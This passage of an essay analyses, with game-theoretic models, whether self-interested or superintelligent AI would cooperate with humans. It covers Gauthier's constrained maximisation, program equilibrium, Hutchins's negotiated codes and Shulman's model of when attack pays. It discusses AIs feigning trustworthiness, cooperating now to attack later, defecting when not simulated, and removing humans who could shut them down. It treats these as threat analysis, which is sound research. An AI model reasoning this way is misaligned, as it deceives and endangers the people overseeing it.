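When half the population is constrained, r is 1/2 and the threshold for p/q is 3. If constrained agents recognise each other 80 percent of the time and cheats fool them 20 percent of the time, p/q is 4. Constrained agents then do better, averaging 0.43 to the cheats' 0.40. If cheats succeed 30 percent of the time, p/q falls to about 2.7 and cheats do better, averaging 0.43 to the constrained agents' 0.42.

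| Share of constrained agents (r) | Value that p/q must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 |
| 0.25 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 |

The threshold rises steeply as constrained agents become rarer, and a lone constrained agent gains nothing because it has nobody to cooperate with. So Gauthier's argument gives agents a reason to join an existing society of cooperators, but, as with Skyrms's stag hunters, it doesn't explain how the first cooperators got started.

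The inequality also doesn't determine how the partners divide the gains. Koons points out that Gauthier's central argument supports trustworthiness and that fairness needs a further argument. Gauthier argued that people should refuse unfair terms, because anyone known to accept them attracts greedy partners. But the philosophers Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman noticed that refusing means forgoing gains. If enough others refuse, greed stops being advantageous, and you can accept whatever offers you get while they forgo gains to deter it. Koons shows that this can itself be a prisoner's dilemma. In his example, two people who both refuse get 2 each and two who both accept get 1 each, but someone who accepts while the other refuses gets 3 and leaves the other with 0.

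Koons repairs the argument by having fair-minded agents shun those who accept unfair terms as well as those who propose them. This can make fairness stable once it is widespread. But he adds that infinitely many dispositions work this way, one for each conception of fairness, so the agents must still coordinate on one. An AI could be perfectly trustworthy under a conception of fairness that left humans with very little.

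### Appearing constrained

The Foole can reply that he only needs to look like a constrained maximiser. Parfit (2001) made this objection to Gauthier, arguing that it would be best merely to appear to have the useful dispositions. If cheats pass as constrained as often as constrained agents do, then p equals q. The ratio p/q is then 1, which is too low to make constraint rational, because the threshold stays above 2 however many constrained agents there are. If half the agents are constrained (r = 1/2) and p and q are both 80 percent, cheats average 0.60 and constrained agents 0.33.

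Gauthier hoped that humans are translucent enough for honesty to be in their interest in practice. Carlsmith argues, in the second of his posts on Hands and Cities, that whether this is so is a fact about particular agents rather than about rationality. On Gauthier's theory, a clumsy con artist might owe you honesty when a skilled one would not, and buying a lie detector would improve your moral standing. Keeping up a lifelong pretence may be harder for a human than being honest, but nobody has shown that the same is true of AI.

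Gauthier's formula also assumes that everyone is equally good at reading everyone else. Suppose instead that an AI reads humans perfectly but humans read the AI imperfectly. Being constrained then adds rp/3 to the AI's average payoff, where p is the chance that a constrained human trusts a constrained AI. Cheating adds 2rq/3, where q is the chance that such a human trusts a cheating AI. Constraint is therefore better for the AI only if p is more than twice q, whatever r is. People might tell the two kinds of AI apart this well if they could inspect the AI's workings or secretly test copies of it, but probably not if they relied on its conversation, which a capable cheat could easily imitate.

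### From a rational disposition to a rational act

Gauthier's second step is also open to dispute. According to MacIntosh's summary in *Two Gauthiers?*, it is rational to acquire the disposition because it brings the most utility you can practically get, and once you have it, it is rational to act on it. Darwall (2022) describes the motivation for this reasoning, which is that the theory that one should always maximise utility is in a way self-defeating, because people governed by it are likely to do worse by its own standard than people governed by a different theory. But a false theory could be useful to accept.

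Parfit argued that it could be rational to give yourself a disposition but irrational to act on it. In an example from Carlsmith, Eccentric Ed offers you ten million dollars to press a button that will, for four hours, dispose you to tear out a handful of your hair whenever someone shouts "Eureka!" You press it and take the money home, and then your roommate shouts "Eureka!" Pressing the button was rational, but tearing out your hair looks pointless because you already have the money.

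MacIntosh and McClennen have both tried to repair this step. In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, MacIntosh finds problems in theories Gauthier put forward in 1984 and 1994. He proposes that it can be rational to treat something else as your aim when doing so advances your original aim. McClennen (2009), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, offers an alternative in which a resolute agent carries out the best plan because it has settled on that plan.

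This dispute may matter less than it seems for predicting how an AI will behave. An agent that has really changed its own decision-making will keep its bargains whether or not philosophers call each act rational, and Carlsmith says he isn't fussed about the label. Koons notes that Gauthier's argument requires that people can change their decision-making in this way, and suggests that they could approximate the change by coming to regard deliberate violations as the worst possible outcome. Software is easier to edit than people, but an agent that can install a constraint might also remove it, unless the constraint gives it a reason not to.

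A larger difficulty is that Gauthier's agents never made the agreement they are supposed to keep. They follow terms that they would have accepted in an imaginary bargaining session. Carlsmith considers one possible justification, the principle that you should do whatever you would have had reason to bind yourself to do in some possible situation. That principle requires far too much. Someone could offer to pay you to bind yourself to almost anything, including tearing out your hair, but an offer nobody made gives you no reason to do it. Gauthier's own answer, given in 2013, was that honouring the imaginary agreement makes society as much like a voluntary association as possible, but an agent that wants only paperclips has no reason to care about that.

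Gauthier's argument is most convincing for an AI that has bound itself, and such an AI must have had something to gain by doing so at the time. An AI that needs human cooperation now and expects to be able to cheat safely later could have a reason to bind itself, but it loses that reason once it can cheat safely.

Parfit pointed out a further problem, that being disposed to carry out your threats could be just as useful as being trustworthy. An agent that would carry out an attack that would ruin both sides can extract more than one that would back down. Gauthier replied that threateners won't follow through, because doing so would not maximise their utility. Carlsmith finds this strange, since Gauthier elsewhere lets agents acquire whatever dispositions serve them. He prefers Gauthier's other reply, that rational agents would commit themselves to not threatening one another. But an agent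 with much more power to hurt its partners than they have to hurt it could expect to gain more from threats, so it has less reason to make that commitment.

### Those with nothing to offer

Gauthier adopted what he called the Lockean proviso to keep the bargain from rewarding earlier violence. *Right Constraints?* (Lehning, 1990) explains that the proviso forbids you to make other people worse off unless you would otherwise become worse off yourself. Failing to improve someone's situation doesn't count as worsening it. In Carlsmith's examples, you may not push a man into a pond, but you may leave him to drown if he is already in it. You also may not take vegetables that another castaway grew on your island, because without him there would have been no garden.

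However, the proviso applies only between agents who mean to cooperate. Carlsmith imagines two men, Big and Little. Each can create either one happy day for himself or two for the other. Big can also burn Little alive and get three happy days for himself. If Big is an egoist, he burns Little, because cooperating would get him only two. If Little could offer only 1.1 days, Big would burn him for 1.2. Under Gauthier's theory this isn't immoral, because Little isn't useful enough to be included. Future generations are in a similar position, because they can't repay us.

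Self-interested agents may refuse to bind themselves to cooperate even when promises are reliably enforced. Slate Star Codex's *Cooperation Un-Veiled* describes a society of a hundred men, numbered from weakest to strongest, in which the stronger man wins every fight at no risk to himself and a god enforces all oaths. Someone proposes a pact banning any oppression that harms the victim more than a hundred times as much as it benefits the oppressor. Mr. 99 would benefit only if Mr. 100 signed, since no one else can oppress him, and Mr. 100 has nothing to gain by signing. Mr. 99 would be giving up the chance to oppress weaker men and getting nothing in return, so he refuses. Mr. 98 then has no reason to sign either, and so on down to Mr. 2.

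The model depends on the stronger man winning every fight. The post suggests a variant in which a man's chance of winning is his share of the two men's combined strength. Mr. 100 would then lose to Mr. 50 one time in three. When dealing with Mr. 50, he would have reason to accept a ban on any oppression that harmed the victim more than twice as much as it benefited the oppressor. The post also suggests letting the weak form coalitions. Both changes bring strong men into the bargain by giving them something to fear.

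Carlsmith ends by worrying that people who want to rebuild ordinary morality out of game theory will make bad predictions about advanced AI systems, which might be to us as Big is to Little. He still thinks Gauthier's kind of cooperation can do a great deal of good, including preventing wars, but he wouldn't rely on it to protect the weak.

### Agents that can read each other's code

Gauthier's translucent agents have to guess at each other's dispositions, but computer programs could in principle read them. With perfect reading, p is 1 and q is 0, so an agent does better by constraining itself whenever r is above zero. Game theorists have studied this possibility using games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's source code before it acts. An equilibrium in the players' choice of programs is called a program equilibrium.

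Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of two charitable funds, each with a final $10,000 to spend. Each fund values a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units and a dollar spent cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both fight global warming, each gets 40,000 units, and if both clean streets, each gets 30,000. If one cleans streets while the other fights global warming, the street cleaner gets 50,000 and the other fund 20,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma with evenly spaced payoffs, like Gauthier's 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

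Now suppose each fund uses a program that fights global warming if the other fund's program is an exact copy, and cleans streets otherwise. If one fund switches to a different program, the other fund's program will clean streets, and the fund that switched will get at most 30,000. Neither fund gains by switching, so both fight global warming, even though they interact only once and neither cares about the other's streets.

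The copy test is fragile, because two programs that would behave identically fail it if they differ by a single character. A program can avoid this problem by cooperating only if it can prove that the other will cooperate. Oesterheld proposed a simpler program, called ϵGroundedFairBot, which cooperates outright 1 percent of the time and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, but at each level there is a 1 percent chance that the chain stops with cooperation, so it eventually ends and both cooperate. A fund loses by cheating this program, because each percentage point it adds to its chance of cleaning streets gains it 100 units from the streets but loses it 198 from the other fund's response.

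Current neural networks lack much of what these programs rely on. The behaviour of a large language model depends on billions of learned numbers, and no known method can prove from those numbers that the model will keep a particular bargain. Two copies of one model could check that their numbers match, but they would also have to compare their instructions and memories, which can change what they do. To simulate a different model, an agent would need a copy of it, and many developers keep their models private. A model that detected it was being simulated might cooperate in the simulation and defect in reality. Each side would also need assurance that the program it had examined was the one making the decisions.

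In program equilibrium, the people who pick the programs make the rational choice, and Conitzer and Oesterheld note that this sidesteps the question of how an agent itself should learn or reason. The theory therefore shows that transparent agents could cooperate if their designers wanted them to, but it does not show that a selfish AI would make itself transparent.

Agents that can't prove what they will do might still be able to prove that they have given up certain options. In a game-theoretic version of disarmament, the players take turns giving up options, and each checks that the other has done so before going further. The steps should be ordered so that neither player can gain by stopping halfway. Conitzer and Oesterheld report that this process doesn't always lead to a good outcome, and that it can be computationally very hard to determine whether it will.

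### Negotiating a shared moral code

Hutchins (2024), in *Morality as Cooperation Part II*, proposes that AI agents with different goals would negotiate a real bargain, unlike the imaginary one Gauthier's agents share. He assumes a group of agents that can negotiate with each other, each selfishly pursuing its own objectives. He also assumes that they can cooperate or defect, that cooperation is positive-sum, and that each agent can adopt a moral code. A code here is a set of limits on what an agent may do, so agents with very different plans can follow the same one.

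In Hutchins's example, one agent wants paperclips and accepts no limits. Another wants profit and limits itself to consensual trade, and a third wants to preserve biodiversity without using violence. The paperclip maximiser is willing to kill or subjugate the others, so they have reason to join forces against it. It might foresee this and change its code. The other agents also have to tighten theirs, because consensual trade allows monopoly and non-violence allows theft. Hutchins expects the process to stop at a code that gives each agent as much freedom to pursue its goals as is compatible with the same freedom for the others. The paperclip maximiser may then buy steel from the profit maximiser.

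Hutchins borrows Immanuel Kant's test of asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way. A selfish agent has no direct interest in the answer, but he gives the test a practical use, since it is easier to get everyone to accept rules that benefit everyone.

The premise that cooperation is positive-sum is plausible, but Hutchins states it only about agents' combined gains, and a single agent may still do better by defecting. Suppose that trade between an AI and some humans creates 10 units, of which the AI gets 6 and the humans 4, and the AI could instead seize 8 and leave the humans with nothing. Trade produces more in total, but a selfish AI would still prefer seizure unless it expected to lose more than 2 units through punishment. The case for a shared code therefore depends mainly on enforcement.

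Enforcement requires others to notice violations. Hutchins wants codes to consist of simple rules about actions, since agents can't see each other's objectives. Killings are usually obvious, but a rule against deception is much harder to police, especially when the deceiver is more capable than those watching it. Someone must also be willing to take on the burden of punishing. Hutchins makes punishment a duty under the code, but each agent would still rather leave it to others, so the group needs to penalise those who shirk. Koons's fair-minded agents had to shun people who accepted unfair terms for much the same reason.

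Hutchins lists seven ways the scheme could fail. A single dominant AI would have no group to answer to, though he thinks this unlikely because several laboratories are competing and each model runs as many separate copies. The group could also split, with AI agents cooperating among themselves and treating humans as irrelevant or as rivals. Some agents could become too powerful for the others to punish. A central enforcer could prevent that, but it might be too weak, or strong enough to become a tyrant. Agents that can support themselves have less need to cooperate, and he expects the danger to rise sharply if the human share of the economy falls below some threshold. An AI that had learned to cooperate only out of self-interest would probably behave like a psychopath, following the rules until it could gain by breaking them.

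The last question on his list is whom the code covers. A rule can be good for every member of a group and terrible for outsiders, and asking what would happen if everyone did the same doesn't settle who counts as everyone. Humans have mostly left other animals out, since doing so is often profitable. Hutchins would like the group to be as large as practical, but he concedes that he can't derive this from first principles. So his argument assumes that humans are members, which is a large part of what he needed to show.

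He suggests testing moral codes in simulated worlds, where agents learn by trial and error to pursue their own objectives and can trade, fight, communicate and form groups. The codes would evolve slowly towards whatever made a group successful, while individual agents looked for loopholes. To keep the simulations manageable, the experimenter would assign each group its code. These experiments could show which codes survive selfish members, but not whether selfish agents would have agreed to those codes or let weaker agents join the negotiation.

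## The argument that a much stronger agent has no need to cooperate

Hutchins's agents negotiate because each can help or hurt the others. Sceptics ask what would keep an AI cooperative once humans could no longer help or hurt it. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways greater intelligence might lead an AI to treat people well. The AI might see that doing so serves its own interests, acquire a lasting benevolent disposition, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They argue that each is insufficient or unlikely unless people deliberately design for it and the right preconditions hold.

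### Three routes from intelligence to benevolence

The first route to benevolence depends on incentives. Lincoln Cannon, who wrote up a talk by Fox in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010), reports Fox's view that this kind of benevolence comes from other people's ability to monitor, punish and reward. Humans may be unable to do any of this to a superintelligence. Fox's example was how humans treat animals, particularly horses, which can kick but whose owners decide whether they are fed, worked or shot.

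Cannon replied that the animal rights movement is gaining influence. That is a fair point about humans, but people who campaign for horses don't expect the horses to repay them. Their success shows that the strong can care about the weak, which nobody in this debate denies, but it doesn't show that self-interest would lead them to do so.

The second route is a lasting disposition to cooperate, like that of Gauthier's constrained maximiser. Such a disposition could outlive the incentives that produced it. But an AI that foresaw its own growth would prefer a disposition that looked permanent but that it could drop later.

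Joshua Fox discusses the third route in *Benevolence*, a LessWrong wiki entry. Humans sometimes start out being good for reward and come to value goodness in its own right, a shift that Immanuel Kant described. Fox thinks this is unlikely in a sufficiently powerful AI, because changing its goals would usually make it less likely to achieve its current ones. An AI that makes paperclips would make fewer of them if it came to love people. It could foresee this and would try to prevent the change.

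Cannon calls Fox's argument weak because natural minds and even existing computer programs have competing goals and adjust their behaviour to the context. He is right that it applies only to an agent with fairly orderly goals and some control over them, and an AI system produced by training may have neither. But if such a system's goals can drift, they can drift away from human welfare as well as towards it, so intelligence alone is still no reason to expect benevolence. Bostrom lists cases in which even an agent with orderly goals would change them. For example, an agent might already want to become compassionate, but somebody would have had to give it that wish.

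In another objection, Cannon asks whether an AI could win chess games or make money if it destroyed the setting in which chess and money exist. For some goals it could not, and the AI would have to preserve whatever the goal required. That might be much less than a flourishing human society. A chess player needs only an opponent, which could be another machine, and calculating digits of pi requires no one else.

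Despite these objections, Cannon agrees completely with Fox's practical conclusion that people should engineer benevolence into a superintelligence rather than wait for it to emerge.

### Why resources and safety serve most goals

An AI that has no reason to help people might also have no reason to harm them. The sceptics therefore need a second argument, which comes from Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies, including acquiring resources, unless someone explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom accepts the underlying idea but dislikes the word "drive", because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns without feeling any drive to do so, because filing avoids trouble that would interfere with their other aims.

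Bostrom points out that matter and energy can serve almost any goal, given good enough technology. An AI could use them to build computers, backups or defences. Even if it cared only about what happened on one small patch of ground, it would have reason to gather resources elsewhere to work out the best use of the patch and to guard it. An AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might also go on acquiring resources to keep checking that it had made 32, though Bostrom adds that this holds only if the extra checking has no relevant downside for the AI.

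An agent also has reason to remove anyone who might switch it off or reprogram it, because either would probably stop it from achieving its goal. Bostrom notes that humans could be such a threat and are certainly made of matter the agent could use. Humans who had built one powerful AI could also build a second with different goals, and the first might regard that as the greater danger.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares model the argument about resources with a small formal world made up of several regions, each a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit to get one unit of energy, which ruins that bit permanently, or spend a unit of energy to flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose that it cares about one region, which starts as 0000, and that humans live in another, which starts as 0101 and which they like as it is. If the agent leaves the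 humans alone, the best it can do is burn two of its own bits and flip the other two, for a score of 2. If it burns all four of the humans' bits, it can flip all four of its own and score 4, so it ruins their region even though it has no hostility towards them.

A little concern for the humans would not necessarily protect them. One of the theorems shows that an agent that cares somewhat about a region will still interfere with it if using the region's resources would gain the agent more elsewhere. In the example, the agent would leave the humans' region alone only if it valued doing so at 2 points or more. The agent could also care about the region but want a different arrangement from the one the humans liked. If it wanted 1s everywhere, it would turn 0101 into 1111, or burn parts of it, and the humans would lose their arrangement.

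The physicist Frank Tipler argued that resources are so abundant that powerful AIs would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that an AI could take Earth's resources as well as those in space. An average square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds about ten times that much energy in plants and other living matter. Tipler is right only if an AI would lose more by stripping the Earth than it would gain. That could be true for an AI in a great hurry to leave, but it doesn't follow from the abundance of resources elsewhere.

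The proofs are sound, but the model leaves out most of what would make seizing resources difficult. Its humans can't fight back, hide anything or call for help, and the agent always finds the best possible plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that trade may be the easiest way to get resources from humans as long as the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. Their agent cooperates as long as cooperation yields more than force, but the model doesn't include the quantities that determine how soon force becomes the better option.

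### A model of when attack pays

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considers AIs that might defeat humanity but could not be confident of success. Such an AI compares what it expects from cooperating with what it would get from a successful attack and from a failed one. He argues that these AIs are less dangerous than the usual discussion suggests, because a lower chance of success also gives them less reason to attack.

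A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the comparison. Everything that an AI and humanity might fight over is worth 100. In peace the AI gets 60 and humans get 40. If the AI attacks, it pays 20 whatever happens, and then takes all 100 with probability p and nothing otherwise. On average an attack is therefore worth 100p − 20, and it beats peace when

100p − 20 > 60, which simplifies to p > 0.8.

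So the AI stays peaceful even when its probability of winning, p, is 0.75. More generally, attacking is better for the AI only if p exceeds the sum of the peaceful share and the losses from conflict, divided by 100.

As the AI grows stronger, p rises. But the threshold may move as well, because a stronger AI can lose less by fighting and can gain more from peace, through better technology or better terms.

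| | AI's peaceful share | AI's cost of conflict | Attack pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60 | 20 | 0.80 |
| Fighting gets cheaper | 60 | 5 | 0.65 |
| Peace also pays better | 85 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Peace pays better still, fighting costs more | 90 | 10 | 1.00 |

An AI with a p of 0.85 would attack in the first two cases and keep the peace in the last two. In the last case, the AI never gains by attacking, even when it is certain to win. Fox's wiki entry therefore goes too far in claiming that benevolence is useful to an AI only while humans are roughly its equals in power.

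This peace can leave the humans with very little, however. An AI will accept any peaceful share worth at least as much to it as an attack, so the most that humans can keep without provoking one is 100(1 − p) plus the AI's losses from fighting. In the starting case, with p at 0.8, they can keep 40. If p rises to 0.95 and those losses fall to 5, they can keep 10. If the AI is certain to win and would still lose 5 by fighting, they can keep only 5. Some peaceful division always exists that both sides prefer to fighting, but as a party gets weaker, its share tends towards what the stronger side would lose by removing it.

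The two sides might also fail to reach that division. Trivedi and colleagues point out that deploying an AI changes the behaviour of everyone around it, so the data it learned from no longer describe the world it acts in. An AI trained to treat the world as fixed could therefore misjudge p, for example by estimating its chances from data collected before people were on their guard. If it believed p was 0.9 when the true value was 0.5, it would start a war that both sides would regret.

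Timing makes a peaceful division harder still. An AI with a p of 0.7 would get 50 from attacking now, less than the 60 it gets from peace. If it expects p to rise to 0.95 and its losses from fighting to fall to 5, an attack later will be worth 90, so its best plan is to cooperate now and attack later. Until it attacked, its conduct would look the same to humans as that of an AI that never intended to attack. If humans suspected the plan, they would have reason to act first, while they still had a 30 percent chance of winning, and they might act against a peaceful AI by mistake.

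The result also depends on the assumption that the value of the spoils is fixed. If the AI could use them better than humans do, so that they were worth 150 to it, attacking would be the better choice once p reached about 0.53. If fighting destroyed much of the spoils, or if the AI needed people to operate what it seized, they might be worth only 75, and attacking would be a mistake at any p. Much of the disagreement between the sceptics and their opponents is about which of these cases to expect.

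Shulman suggests two ways to make peace more attractive if nobody can build reliably safe AI. One is to build systems that want only a modest amount of resources. An AI that had no use for more than 50 would already be satisfied with its 60. Bostrom's paperclip checker shows how this could fail, since an AI might want more resources just to recheck its paperclips, but going to war for them would mean risking defeat. Modest wants should therefore restrain an AI that is unsure of winning more than one that could take everything safely.

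He also suggests that humans credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what an AI gets from cooperating and what it could get from successful aggression. If humans raised its peaceful share from 60 to 75, the threshold would rise from 0.8 to 0.95. Giving AI systems legal rights would be one way to make such a commitment binding.

### Comparative advantage

Hall's argument from comparative advantage is perhaps the most familiar reply to the sceptics, and Thompson uses it too. Thompson's AI could be better than people at everything, including mining zinc, but still gain more by leaving the zinc to humans if its processors had more valuable work to do, such as interstellar engineering.

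This is correct, but it doesn't guarantee that people could live on what they earned. Suppose that an hour of a processor's time is worth $50 in engineering, and that a processor can sort as much ore in an hour as a person can in ten. Doing a person-hour of sorting itself costs the AI $5 in lost engineering, so it will pay a person up to $5 an hour. But suppose that it can build and run additional processors for $2 an hour each. It can then sort ore without taking processors away from engineering, and a person-hour of sorting costs it only 20 cents, so it will pay a person no more than that. A person who needs $2 an hour for food can't live on 20 cents, although both sides would still gain from the trade.

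The theory of comparative advantage assumes a fixed number of workers on each side. This is usually a reasonable simplification for trade between countries, because human populations change slowly. It is a poor one for software, which its owner can copy as long as there is hardware to run it. Limits on chips and electricity could keep AI labour scarce for a long time, and human wages might do well while those limits lasted. But the land and energy used to feed people could also be used to run processors, and the more productive user can outbid the other. Owners kept far fewer horses once engines were cheap, even though horses remained better at some jobs.

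The theory also doesn't rule out theft, as Hall's example showed. Economists can usually ignore theft because courts and police deal with it. But a much stronger AI may not have to obey any court, so trade would have to benefit it more than seizure even without the threat of punishment.

### Rulers with a lasting stake

Thompson's best answer to the sceptics works without courts. A ruler who expects to collect from the same people for a long time has a stake in their overall output, which the economist Mancur Olson called an encompassing interest. This is why Thompson's rational autocrat taxed people instead of plundering them. With the values used earlier, plunder yielded 10 at once and 2 in each later period, while taxing yielded 6 in every period, so the AI taxed if δ, the weight it gave the next period, was at least 0.5.

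The AI gets only 2 in each period after plundering because nobody else is producing. If it can partly replace the people it plundered, and gets 5 in each later period instead, it taxes only if its discount factor δ is at least 0.8. If it can get 6 without them, it plunders however patient it is. So the argument for taxing rather than plundering is strong for an AI that depends on human work, and it gets weaker as the AI automates that work.

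Thompson, like Hall, expects AIs to be patient because they have no natural lifespan. Patience is less reassuring once replacing people is an option. Suppose that for a single payment of 20 the AI can install machines that will yield 9 in every later period. It would no longer care whether people went on producing, so it would also take 10 from them now instead of 6. Switching leaves it 16 worse off now and 3 better off in each later period, which is worthwhile if

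3δ/(1 − δ) > 16, or δ > 0.84, approximately.

With these numbers, an AI whose δ is below 0.5 plunders at once, one with a δ between 0.5 and 0.84 taxes, and a more patient one replaces its subjects. Thompson warns that short horizons would encourage a powerful AI to grab what it can, whereas some researchers hope that such "myopic" AIs would be less inclined to seek power. He is right about an AI that is already in control, but a very long horizon could be just as dangerous to people whom machines can replace.

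He describes two other ways the weak might be protected. One requires rival AIs, each strong enough to keep the others out of its territory. If the local AI takes too much, people move some of their zinc production to a rival's territory and never bring it back. The local AI expects this, so it takes only a small share. The threat works only if some rival would take less, perhaps because it has little use for zinc. It also protects only wealth that people can move, such as their skills, and not their farms or mines.

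The other defence works even if the AI has only one chance to take anything. People produce just enough to live on and promise to produce more if the AI pays in advance. The AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined yet. Let E be the value of the trade to the AI, I the value of ignoring people and doing something else, and β the weight it gives to goods that arrive later. The AI pays in advance if βE ≥ I. If E is 10 and I is 6, it pays if β is at least 0.6. If the AI finds better uses for its time and I rises to 9.5, β has to be at least 0.95. Once I exceeds 10, the AI won't trade.

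Weak groups have long bargained by withholding their work, but this protects only what people have yet to make. An AI with its own machines could take land, sunlight and the zinc in the ground directly, whether or not anyone agreed to work. Thompson also considers a self-sufficient AI that harms people only as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to pollute less if the deal were cheap enough to define and enforce. They would need something it wanted, and it would need a reason not to take the payment and keep polluting.

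### Coexistence without mutual need

People are far more intelligent than ants, crows and gut bacteria, but share the world with all of them. People depend on the bacteria for digestion and mostly ignore the ants, which take little that people want and would be very hard to exterminate. So a great inequality in intelligence doesn't always lead to war, even when the stronger side feels no affection for the weaker.

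In the conflict model, a much stronger AI can still do better by leaving humans alone. Suppose an AI has spread so widely that humans hold only 1 of the 100 units, and removing them would use up 2. The AI would lose by attacking even if it were certain to win. This is the strongest argument for coexistence, and it relies on neither trade nor kindness. It does depend on removal continuing to take more resources than people's holdings are worth, and both sceptics and optimists have to guess whether it will.

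Fear of a rival could make attacking more attractive to the AI than peace. Suppose that free humans have a 5 percent chance of building another AI that would take everything from the first one. Peace is then worth only 95 percent of 99, or about 94, while an attack certain to succeed is worth 98. The AI would have reason to act even against people who were using almost nothing it wanted. Watching them and destroying their computers might take fewer resources than killing them, in which case they would survive without control over their future. A stronger species can also do immense harm without attacking anyone. People have driven many animal species extinct by clearing their habitats for other uses.

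In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss the possibility that AIs would want power, but not strongly enough to seek human extinction. They compare AIs with nation-states, which also want power. The comparison helps to show that a desire for power need not be unlimited. It is less useful for very unequal relations, because states usually face other states that can hurt them, and their governments depend on people. Cappelen and his colleagues also accept that nation-states pose serious risks of extinction-level catastrophe over the kind of timeframe the paper considers.

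According to a talk abstract on Omohundro's website (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), posing a problem can be much easier than solving it, which seems to let some weaker entities coexist with stronger ones. In encryption, for example, each binary digit added to a well-designed key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. A defender can therefore offset a doubling of the attacker's computing power by adding one digit, which takes very little extra computation. The argument rests on an unproven but widely held conjecture in computer science that some problems whose answers are easy to check are hard to solve.

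In the conflict model, easy-to-use defences such as cryptography increase the resources an attacker needs or lower its chance of winning. They protect secrets and digital money well. They do much less to protect bodies, crops and power stations, which an attacker can damage without breaking any cryptography. An attacker who can't break a key may also be able to persuade or threaten the person who holds it.

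### Punishment by other AI systems

Other AIs might protect people when people could not protect themselves. Bostrom's argument about resources applies most clearly to a superintelligence without serious rivals. If several AIs have already divided up the available resources, a latecomer may find nothing left to take, and each AI has to consider how the others would respond if it tried to seize more. An AI that attacked humans would also show other AIs how it might behave, and they might wonder whether it would attack them next.

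If a rival's response would add 15 to the AI's losses from conflict in the starting case, the threshold would rise from 0.8 to 0.95. But the rival would need a reason to defend the humans. Suppose two equally strong AIs could together seize the humans' 40 units and split them equally, each losing 5 in the process. Each would gain 15. An AI that defended the humans instead would give up that gain and might also have to fight the other AI. It would defend them only if it expected to lose more than that by letting the attack succeed, for example because it traded with the humans or feared being the next victim.

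That fear protects the weak only if the strong think the weak are in the same position as they are. Two AIs that could inspect each other's code, as in a program equilibrium, might be quite sure that neither would attack the other, so neither would need a general rule against attacking anyone. Mr. 99, in the society of a hundred men, also had no interest in protecting the men below him. So having many AIs instead of one makes conquest riskier, but it helps humans most when at least some of the AIs depend on them.

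### Hoarding and taking turns

Defenders of cooperation can also appeal to simulations in which agents that take turns with a resource do better than agents that try to hoard it. To see why, suppose two equally strong agents want a machine worth 10 a day to whoever uses it. If they take turns, each averages 5 a day. A hoarder has to fight for the machine every day. It wins half the time but loses 2 a day to fighting, so it averages 3.

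Sceptics object that the agents in such simulations are equally strong. If the hoarder wins nine fights in ten, it averages 7, which is more than it would get by taking turns. In this example, hoarding is the better policy whenever the chance of winning exceeds 0.7. Only the agents' relative strength has changed; the machine and the agents' foresight are the same. To settle how a superintelligence would treat people, a simulation would have to let one side become far stronger than the other and test whether the stronger side kept taking turns.

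## Why natural selection favours helping relatives and neighbours

Animals often help others that can neither repay nor hurt them, which a purely self-interested agent would have no reason to do. A bird feeds chicks that will never feed it, and a worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal that threatens the hive. Natural selection can spread such behaviour even when it is bad for the individual.

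Natural selection favours helping some recipients much more than others, and this is the biological basis for the claim that benevolence is selective. The theory is about biological altruism, though, which doesn't require benevolence.

### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when selection favours helping. Let c be the number of offspring that an act costs the helper, and b the number of extra offspring that it brings the recipient. Let r be their relatedness, which for a rare gene variant is roughly the chance that the recipient carries it too, given that the helper does. Selection favours the act if

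rb > c.

Suppose a rare genetic variant makes its carriers helpful. Each time a carrier helps, it has c fewer offspring and the recipient has b more. The helper's loss reduces the number of copies of the variant, but the recipient's gain increases it if the recipient is also a carrier. The variant spreads if recipients carry it often enough for the gain in copies to outweigh the loss.

A carrier got the variant from one of its parents, and that parent had a 1/2 chance of also passing it to a full sibling. A sibling that inherited the variant has a 1/2 chance of passing it to its own child, so relatedness to a nephew is 1/4. Relatedness to an uncle is also 1/4, so relatedness to the uncle's child, a first cousin, is 1/8. The table shows what happens when an act lowers the helper's fitness by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3.

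| Recipient | Relatedness (r) | r × 3 | Does selection favour the act? | Benefit needed at a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sibling | 1/2 | 1.5 | Yes | More than 2 |
| Nephew | 1/4 | 0.75 | No | More than 4 |
| First cousin | 1/8 | 0.375 | No | More than 8 |

*Two Sides of the Same Coin?* (Webster, Cottrell and colleagues, 2012) gives a starker version. If you could save three drowning siblings by giving up your own life, selection would favour doing it, because each sibling has a relatedness of one half to you and the three add up to 1.5, which is more than 1. If they were first cousins, selection would favour saving yourself. Animals don't have to do this arithmetic, because a habit of feeding whatever is in the nest will spread if the nest usually contains the animal's own young.

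### Measuring relatedness against the population

Any two people share almost all of their DNA, so relatedness can't simply be the proportion of genes that two individuals have in common. What matters is whether help reaches other carriers more often than it would if helpers picked recipients at random. Biologists therefore measure relatedness against the population average. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* gives the formula

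R = (Q − Q̄)/(1 − Q̄),

where Q is the chance that the helper and the recipient carry the same variant, and Q̄ is the chance that two random members of the population do.

*Sperm Sociality* gives an example with two equally common variants. Strangers match half the time and sisters match three quarters of the time, so the sisters' relatedness is (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.5. If one variant became so common that strangers matched 90 percent of the time, sisters would match 95 percent of the time, but the sisters' relatedness would still be 0.5 and the strangers' would still be zero.

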